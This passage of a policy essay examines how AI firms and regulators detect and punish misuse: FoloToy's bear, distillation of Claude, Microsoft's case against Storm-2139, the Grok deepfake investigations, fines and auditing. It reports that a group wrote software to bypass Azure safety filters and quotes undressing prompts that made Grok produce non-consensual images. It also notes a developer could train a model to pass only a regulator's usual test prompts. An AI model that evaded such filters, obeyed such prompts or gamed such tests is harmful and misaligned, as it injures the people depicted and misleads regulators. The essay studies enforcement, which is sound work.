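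Supporters of a duty can answer that the user had already lost much of her privacy when about a dozen OpenAI employees read her conversations. Some of them thought the police should know, but executives overruled them. OpenAI also benefits from being seen as a safe place to confide, which is a reason not to leave the decision to it alone. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, asks how many similar cases OpenAI knew about and "decided to bury". The firm has a stake in the answer, but nobody outside OpenAI can give one without published figures.

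Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. A similar rule for violent content would be harder to write, because a description of a shooting may be part of a crime novel, whereas an abusive image is usually illegal whatever its owner intends.

The effect of a reporting duty would depend on what triggers it. Under a law that copied OpenAI's old threshold, the company could have made the same decision in June 2025 and argued that it had complied. A duty to report every account banned for violence would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. It would also have sent the police an unknown number of others, which could have overwhelmed them, as in Fresno, where phone lines jammed when an agency got many more cases than its staff could handle.

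A narrower duty seems more promising, under which companies would send serious but uncertain cases to a specialist team of police and mental-health workers. The team would check existing records before anyone visited the user. In Tumbler Ridge, such a team might have connected the conversations with the earlier police contacts. The team would still need a real name or address, which an AI company may not have, and enough staff to follow a case for months.

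## Developers cut off by the AI companies whose models they use

The Tumbler Ridge shooter used her own ChatGPT account, so OpenAI could at least link her messages to one another. When the customer is an application developer, the AI company receives requests from the developer's software and may know nothing about the people using it. The heaviest penalty the company can impose on its own is to cut off the developer's API key, which stops the product for all its users.

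### One key, many users

A single key or account can carry requests from many people. When Anthropic looked into a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus, it found that the account behind it belonged to a reseller passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

If 20 of an app's 10,000 users are misusing it, revoking the developer's API key stops them but also cuts off the 9,980 who did nothing wrong. A developer can make this less likely by tagging each request with an anonymous code for the user who made it, so that the AI company can block individual users. But this requires the developer to cooperate, and it doesn't help when the developer is the offender.

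Anthropic's September report describes one such developer, a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their members as human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented personalities, who talked to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. The deception wasn't visible in any single conversation, so Anthropic had to look at the whole business to see it.

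The developer is also a paying customer, so an AI company loses revenue when it cuts the developer off, whereas New York collects money when it catches a speeder. This gives the company a reason to prefer a warning, especially for a big client. The cases below don't show whether companies are more lenient with big clients, because none involves a large client buying access openly.

### FoloToy's talking bear

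FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published its tests of Kumma and three other AI toys. Kumma told the testers how to find and light matches, and it discussed sexual topics at length when they raised them. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after the report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

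OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer and that it monitors and enforces them, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. But the suspension followed a complaint from people who had bought the teddy bear and talked to it. It isn't known whether OpenAI's own systems had already flagged the bear.

Software could easily have missed the problem. Advice on lighting a match is harmless to most adults, so the danger depended on who was listening, and OpenAI received only what the toy sent. The testers knew the toy was for children, and OpenAI may have been able to infer this if FoloToy's instructions to the model mentioned children.

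FoloToy suffered from the publicity as well as the suspension. The company said it would withdraw Kumma for a safety audit, and The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* found the bear still listed online but sold out. These events came so close together that nobody can tell whether the report or the suspension led to the withdrawal. Because FoloToy sells to parents, it might have withdrawn the toy even if OpenAI had done nothing.

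FoloToy then changed supplier. The news agency AFP reports that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now runs on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI's suspension therefore stopped the bear from chatting only until FoloToy connected it to another model, after which OpenAI could no longer monitor what it told children. The new version may be safer, but that depends on FoloToy's audit and Coze's safeguards. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025), R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, welcomed the removal of one bad product but called it "far from a systemic fix".

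### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

FoloToy bought access under its own name. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation mostly hid theirs.

AI companies routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese labs it accuses of this mostly got access through resellers, who open accounts under false identities or use stolen API keys.

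In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that the AI lab of Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Its September report gives a much higher figure for Alibaba and adds new accusations:

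| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
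| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The September count may be larger because traffic grew over the summer or because Anthropic searched more thoroughly.

If Anthropic's figures are right, neither its bans nor the public accusation in February stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in its February total, though better detection could account for some of that increase.

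The Alibaba case shows why bans achieved so little. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 each. If a replacement account cost $20 (an invented figure) and lasted a day, bans would add about 2 cents to Alibaba's cost per exchange. If Anthropic closed each account within an hour, bans would add about 56 cents.

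Anthropic has also tried to make the copied material less valuable, which, unlike a ban, doesn't require finding the right accounts first. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so the saved transcripts are less useful for training another model. Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the model's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

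Some of the people behind this traffic did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as Kimi's. One user, an engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned company, revealed working passwords this way. Banning those accounts could interrupt a service that Moonshot's customers had bought in good faith.

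### Accuser and competitor

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for US limits on exports of advanced chips. In February it argued that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't show that the limits have failed. It says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matches with the public profiles of lab staff, but outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records.

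Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of distillation. This gives the claim some support because OpenAI has its own records, but OpenAI also competes with Moonshot.

Political leaders have made stronger claims than the public evidence supports. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The White House said specifically that Moonshot had copied Fable, but Anthropic's September report offers little support for that.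 The only distillation case involving Fable that Anthropic mentions is an attempt by Zhipu, and the requests it traced to Moonshot went mostly to Claude Opus, a less capable line of models.

In September several US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation that names six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). An advisory carries no penalty. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

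Distillation is common, as both the ministry and Anthropic say, and Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and normal industry practice begins. But opening thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards would be wrong however the buyer used the answers, so a useful reply would have to address the accounts.

When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September Anthropic accused SenseTime too, saying it had bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors.

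### What a court added against Storm-2139

Microsoft went further than bans and public accusations against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to the company, the group built an unauthorised product on the OpenAI models Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service. Members collected paying customers' API keys, wrote software to get around the safety filters, and resold access. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

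Microsoft could cancel any key it knew was stolen. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Microsoft alleges that the group used the stolen keys from July to September 2024 and would have continued if it hadn't cancelled and replaced them. It also expected the attacks to resume once the group found more keys.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The judge let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft could not have done this by banning accounts, because the site wasn't a Microsoft account.

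The case also helped Microsoft identify who was involved. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the first filing allowed the company to gather more information about the group. In February 2025 Microsoft publicly named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more in the US but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries.

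The seizure frightened at least some members. They speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft announced that this was evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact", but in the complaint, dated the same day, it told the court that the defendants were a continuing threat. Both claims may be true, though a company asking for an injunction has a reason to stress the danger. People who panic about a lawsuit can still return to the same business a month later under new names.

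In one claim, Microsoft seeks $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its access controls, or $500,000 to $6.25 million for 2,500 acts. Collecting that from someone in Iran would be very difficult. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later list of its cases, describes the seizure but mentions no judgment or arrest.

Two cases on the same list also led to arrests or prison sentences. After Microsoft seized 240 web domains from a group that sold phishing kits, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. In another phishing case, Nigerian authorities made arrests a few months after a seizure. An American court can take away a website in a day, but punishing a person abroad depends on the authorities there.

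Seizing an account seller's websites can also make banned accounts harder to replace. In 2023 Microsoft took over the websites of a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale to criminals. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. It gives no comparison with other services, so the sellers may have moved to those. Still, if labs get thousands of Claude accounts from the same few resellers, suing a reseller could do more than banning its accounts one by one.

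Judges may want to see that a company has tried its own remedies first. Another Microsoft case concerned fraudulently obtained certificates that made harmful software look trustworthy. In May 2026, a New York court noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates without stopping the defendants, who had used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass identity checks. The failure of these revocations supported the case for a seizure, according to *Computer Crime* on the legal blog Internet Cases.

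### What each penalty costs

Nobody has measured how much these penalties harm developers, so the table is a judgement based on the cases above. A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a developer can send in a given time.

| Penalty | Small firm | Large firm | Firm in another jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Little, unless it has no other supplier | Some staff time | Little |
| Rate limit | A slow product and some lost customers | Moderate if it can use other models | Little if it has many accounts |
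| Loss of the key | The product stops until the firm finds another supplier | Disruption, but it can afford to switch | The price of replacement accounts |
| Public naming | Possibly the end of a product | Damage to its reputation, though it can answer back | Depends on how customers at home react |
| Lawsuit | Legal fees could close it | Affordable unless damages are large | Little unless the court can reach its websites or money |
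| Government restriction | Severe if it depends on that market | Loss of a market or of key supplies | Potentially the most severe, though its government may retaliate |

Losing an API key hurts a firm most when it trades under its own name and depends on one supplier. FoloToy trades under its own name, but it found another model. A lab that buys accounts in bulk loses little from each ban, much as UN diplomats lost little from each parking ticket before New York could take their license plates.

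Naming a company can hurt it in ways the accuser can't predict. Chinese officials defended the labs against the charge of copying American models, and some customers at home may admire them for it. The claim that labs sent their own users' data to an American company is more awkward, because a Chinese company that had trusted Kimi with its internal documents would have good reason to care. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, put that claim in the headline of *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

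An AI company can impose only the first four of these penalties by itself. It can't fine anyone without a court or a law.

### Developers flagged by mistake

Anthropic lists the signs of distillation as massive volume, highly repetitive prompts and a focus on a few valuable skills. Many honest products use Claude in the same way. A company that uses it to summarise insurance claims would send nearly identical instructions tens of thousands of times a day. Anthropic's own example of a suspicious prompt is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which would be normal from a business that sells data analysis.

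A distillation campaign is recognizable because it sends the same prompt through hundreds of coordinated accounts, which most honest businesses have no reason to do. But a legitimate service that routes requests for many customers could easily look similar, and it may not know that one of them is copying Claude. Such services are therefore probably the most likely to be cut off by mistake.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together. This makes sense against a lab with thousands of accounts, but a wrong attribution does more damage, because an innocent company could lose all its accounts at once.

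Delay is also more expensive for a developer than for an ordinary user. If an app earns $5,000 a day and its developer waits ten days for a successful appeal, the developer loses $50,000 and any customers who leave in the meantime. An ordinary user who waits ten days is inconvenienced. Anthropic's published appeal figures don't separate developers from other users, so outsiders can't tell how often businesses are wrongly cut off or how long they wait.

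A court offers a more independent check, but it wouldn't help most small developers, since suing over a mistaken ban could easily cost more than the account is worth. Courts also sometimes act before hearing both sides. The judge let Microsoft seize Storm-2139's website while the case was still sealed, so the group couldn't object first, and the first decision rested on Microsoft's evidence alone. That was reasonable because the group could have moved the site overnight if warned.

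AI companies can reduce the damage by choosing a narrower remedy. When thieves used its customers' keys, Microsoft replaced the keys and left the accounts open. If a developer's traffic merely looks suspicious, an AI company could limit the developer's requests and allow two days for an explanation before cutting off access. But OpenAI would have been wrong to wait two days for an explanation when FoloToy's toy bear was telling children how to light matches.

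## Grok and the laws that fine the makers of AI models

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because its teddy bear ran on OpenAI's model. No supplier could do the same to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it trains its own model, Grok, which it offers inside Musk's social network, X. From late 2025, people on X used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Musk's companies could see who had asked for the images and ban those users, but they had also built the tool. So the companies running the detection system were themselves suspected offenders, and only governments could punish them. By early December 2026, neither the UK nor the European Union had fined them over the images.

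### What happened on X

Making the images took no technical skill. According to LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026), users typed prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", and Grok altered the photograph. Euronews (2026) puts the number of sexually explicit images made without consent in the millions.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number by extrapolating from a sample of Grok's images, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

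Users, journalists and campaigners drew attention to the pictures. X's own software may have flagged some of the prompts, but outsiders could count the pictures without X's records because Grok's account posted them publicly. If people had made the same pictures in the separate Grok app and kept them private, outsiders would have had almost nothing to count.

X first treated the problem as misuse by its customers. In early January it warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. It later said it had removed the sexualised images of children and banned the users who made them, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. It also stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. That change probably mattered more than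 the bans, since a working block applies to every account, not just the banned ones.

X announced the block by January 15, ten days after the UK regulator Ofcom first contacted the company. By then Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and news outlets around the world had covered the story. These pressures, none of which was a fine, came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them led the company to act.

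### Three investigations

| Authority | Case opened (2026) | Main question | Maximum penalty | Fine over Grok by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | January 12 | Did X assess and limit the risk of illegal content? | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | None |
| European Commission | January 26 | Did X assess Grok's risks before adding it to the platform? | 6% of worldwide turnover | None |
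| California attorney general | January 14 | Did xAI break state law by enabling the images? | $2,500 per violation under the unfair-competition law; other laws may add to this | Apparently none |

Two days after opening his case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. The letter carried no penalty by itself. If he sued and a court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, the unfair-competition law would allow a penalty of up to $25 million.

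Ofcom has gone furthest in gathering its own evidence. It sent X legally binding requests for information, then announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open at its last update in October. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which tells a company what Ofcom thinks it did wrong.

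That update also describes a smaller problem that Ofcom identified on X, where accounts that had not proved their users' age could see pornography in certain conditions. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding. Telling X about the problem was enough here without a fine, but Ofcom has the power to fine the company a tenth of its revenue, and the fix probably cost little.

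Ofcom can punish a simpler offence much more easily. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering an information request. Anyone can see whether a site checks ages by visiting it. The Grok case, however, depends on whether X's risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient" and whether its safeguards were proportionate, and X can dispute both.

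The UK's Online Safety Act also didn't cover some of the conduct. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally covers images created by a chatbot only if users can share them with other users on the service, if the chatbot searched the internet to make them, or if they are pornographic. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. The UK's data-protection regulator opened its own case against X and xAI. On February 6, it became a crime in the UK to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one.

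The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce serious risks in their own services. It ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). One question in the investigation is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

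Vergnolle read the three regular reports that X had published and found that none assessed Grok, so they would not have alerted anyone to its risks. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. She argues that X had to include Grok in the reports because it was part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep a risky product out of its reports by treating it as a separate service.

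The EU has fined X before, for other breaches. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined it €120 million ($137 million) for breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks. X challenged the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). But X also offered to correct the breaches, and the Commission accepted its measures in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. The fine may have led to these corrections even though X was still contesting it.

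Late tickets worked about as well as prompt ones in Říčany, but that is weak evidence of how a company will respond when it expects two years of investigation followed by an appeal. The company can replace its model several times in two years, so a fine may be for a product that no longer exists.

### A ban that makes detection part of the defence

Since December 2, 2026, an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment's text. The bans do not apply to the images that Grok made the previous winter.

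A developer can break this rule either by releasing a system for the purpose of making such images, or by releasing a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and makes them foreseeably and repeatedly without significant technical modification. A developer has therefore not necessarily broken the law if its model produces one such image after an elaborate attack.

The safeguards must prevent misuse and correct misuse that someone observes or reports. The adopted text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible measures. A developer can therefore cite its monitoring in its defence, but its records can also count against it. If its software flagged 5,000 undressing requests in a week and the company changed nothing, the log would help a regulator prove that the misuse was foreseeable.

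This could tempt a company to look less closely. The law limits the temptation, because a company without adequate safeguards may be in breach whether or not it kept count. Regulators would give companies more reason to look if they treated a company that found and quickly fixed a problem much more leniently than one that was unaware of it.

The ban covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people that show neither. Many of Grok's "put her in a bikini" images of adults would therefore probably be lawful under this rule, although the makers could still break other laws. The separate ban on abuse material covers children.

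The AI Act places no obligations on people who use AI to make such images for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so punishing them is a matter for national criminal law.

In June, one national regulator said that the EU had not fully defined how national authorities would share enforcement of the ban with the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The final text makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems built on the developer's own general-purpose model, with a few exceptions, and AI systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to fall into both categories. A national authority would normally supervise a small "nudify" app that runs on someone else's model.

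### The maximum fines

The nudification ban is one of several rules that let a government fine a model developer. The others cover how developers document their models and manage severe risks.

| Law | Who is likely to detect a breach | Who decides | Maximum fine | Maximum at $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office, from company documents, tests, complaints and whistleblowers | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
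| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Victims, users, researchers and regulators | The AI Office or a national authority | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $3.5 billion |
| California's SB 53 | The company, its employees or the public | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Mainly the company, which must report incidents | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

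The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models require every developer to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026.

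The duties had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them. Comparing companies' disclosures from that year with those from the next could help show what the threat of a fine adds, although better guidance and public pressure could also change companies' behaviour.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for a report. Both laws target events such as an attack that kills dozens of people, so neither was written for sexualised images.

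A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute. California's maximum for one violation is less than 11 minutes of its revenue, and New York's higher maximum is about half an hour. The EU's 3% is 11 days:

**3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion = 1,500 × California's maximum for one violation**

SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the $1 million cap is always less than 0.2% of revenue. That share shrinks as a company grows, which would not happen if the cap were a percentage. Both EU fines switch from the fixed amount to the percentage at €500 million in turnover.

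The AI Office can add daily penalties to make a company obey an order under the nudification ban. The law is awkwardly worded, but the limit seems to be 5% of average daily turnover, which for this company would be nearly $7 million a day. These penalties may matter more than the original fine, because the company can stop them by fixing the model.

These are maximums, and a typical fine would probably be far lower. By the expected-penalty formula, a $1.5 billion fine with a 1 in 1,500 chance of being imposed has the same expected cost as a $1 million fine that is certain. Companies have lawyers who can make that calculation, so they may weigh a large but unlikely fine more carefully than a driver would. But companies also learn from experience, and nearly eleven months after the first Grok case opened, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had imposed a fine over Grok.

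### Evidence without an outside sensor

New York City owns its speed cameras. A speeding driver doesn't operate them, choose what they record or decide whether the city sees the photographs. No government has a comparable device inside an AI company. The prompts, the model's answers, the safety tests and the staff's warnings are all stored on computers the company controls, so a regulator has to obtain them some other way.

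The company's own reports are the easiest source of information to obtain. Laws such as SB 53 punish a developer for hiding an incident, but only if someone finds out that it happened. A report can also be accurate about everything it covers and still omit the product that causes the harm, as X's reports show. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying which products a report must cover.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a report leaves out. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who raise serious risks. Another EU channel serves companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may notice faults early, but they might hesitate to report a supplier that can cut off their access. Regulators cannot count on whistleblowers, so the probability of detection varies with the willingness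 of a few employees to come forward.

Outside testing is more like a speed camera. Ofcom's researchers could use ordinary-looking accounts to ask Grok for forbidden images and record how often it produced them. Suppose a regulator sent a model 1,000 prompts every month asking it to undress people in photos, and the law allowed it to produce no more than five such images. A model that produced 80 would clearly fail, and the regulator could fine its maker almost automatically.

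No law in the table sets such a number. The EU requires safeguards to be "reasonable and adequate", a test that can cover new kinds of misuse but requires a judgement in every case. Under a numerical test, a developer could train its model to refuse the prompts the regulator usually uses but not similar ones, and testers would need legal authority to handle any abuse material they obtained. Testing a public product also reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

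Under the July amendment, the AI Office may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff, demand access to an AI system and bring in outside experts. It can do this only for the AI systems it supervises, and it has to choose its targets, so its inspections are more like tax audits than speed cameras. Much of the evidence about an American company will also be in America.

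### Auditors by December 31

The US government is relying on auditors that the AI companies hire. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

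Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor could be in place for the first month without settled standards to check against. This matters little if the auditor's early work is learning how each company operates. A bigger problem is that the arrangement rests on a promise, so breaking it would usually lead to embarrassment or political trouble rather than a statutory fine.

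An auditor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

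The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the quality of a safety test. Still, the six companies' arrangement resembles the one that worked badly in Gujarat, at least in who hires the auditors. The government could copy the version that worked better by assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second team repeat part of their work. Under the EU's amendment, the AI Office avoids the problem by appointing its own outside experts.

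### How polluters respond to monitoring

Inspections on known dates can improve behaviour on those dates only. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors have taken a reading just once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to show that the air near these monitors was significantly dirtier on days they were off.

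The average difference was only 1% to 2%, but it was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials helped to keep pollution down on those days. The study therefore covers whole areas, including their local authorities, and not only firms.

Zou could discover this because the satellite kept measuring when the monitors on the ground did not. An AI regulator that announced its test dates might have no similar way to see what the model did for the rest of the month. Unannounced tests from accounts that look like any other customer's would make it harder for a company to tighten its safeguards only for the tests.

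The EU's fines are large, but punishment alone may not reliably deter companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review, pooled studies of corporate deterrence and found that neither laws alone nor punishment alone had a consistent effect on offending. Regular inspections looked more promising, particularly when the regulator also explained to firms how to comply, and combining several measures produced the clearest reductions.

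Fines may still be useful, since the combinations of measures often included them. The studies also varied in quality, and many could count only the offences that authorities had found. More inspections can uncover more violations even while companies are behaving better, so a useful policy can look like a failure.

Ofcom's handling of X's age checks fits the pattern the review favours. The regulator investigated, told the company what was wrong and could impose a large fine if the company refused to fix it. That approach has not yet produced a result on the Grok images. Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

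## Where evidence from roads does not carry over to AI

Ofcom has to judge whether X did enough to limit the risks from Grok, while a speed camera only measures a car's speed. Most of the other differences between roads and AI also make it harder for an AI company to change behaviour by detecting and punishing misuse. But an AI company can refuse a request before any harm happens, whereas a camera can't stop a speeding car.

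### Judging intent instead of speed

Unlike speeding, misuse of AI often depends on intent. Many people have innocent reasons to translate a romantic message into Indonesian, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing Indonesian men for money.

Software that has to guess at intent will make mistakes, and even rare mistakes add up when misuse is much rarer still. Suppose an AI company checks 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its software catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

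**True flags = 1,000 × 95% = 950**

**False flags = 99,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000**

If AI misuse is rare enough, fewer than 1% of a detector's flags will be right, even if it catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate use. The same error rates would work well on a road because speeding is much more common. While Toronto's cameras were running, about 2% of vehicles at the camera sites were going at least 11 km/h over the limit. Out of 100 million vehicles, a system with these error rates would correctly flag 1.9 million and wrongly flag 98,000, so 95% of its flags would be right.

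A second review helps a great deal. The table assumes that each extra review keeps 90% of the true flags and dismisses 99% of the false ones:

| Stage | True flags left | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second review | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| After a third review | 770 | 10 | 99% |

With the second review, the company misses 230 of the 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 50. If people did that review at five minutes a flag, it would take about 8,400 hours, the work of four full-time employees for a year. If another AI model did it, people could read the remaining 1,855 flags in about 155 hours.

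These figures assume that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both are misled by the same things, such as violent language in a crime novel, the second might dismiss only 80% of the false flags. That would leave 20,000 false flags, and only 4% of the remaining flags would be correct.

A company can reduce this risk by using a different kind of system for the second review. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that GPT-4, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, did better than every specialised detector in the comparison. The specialised detectors often reacted to superficial patterns. GPT-4 is now old, so current models would probably do better.

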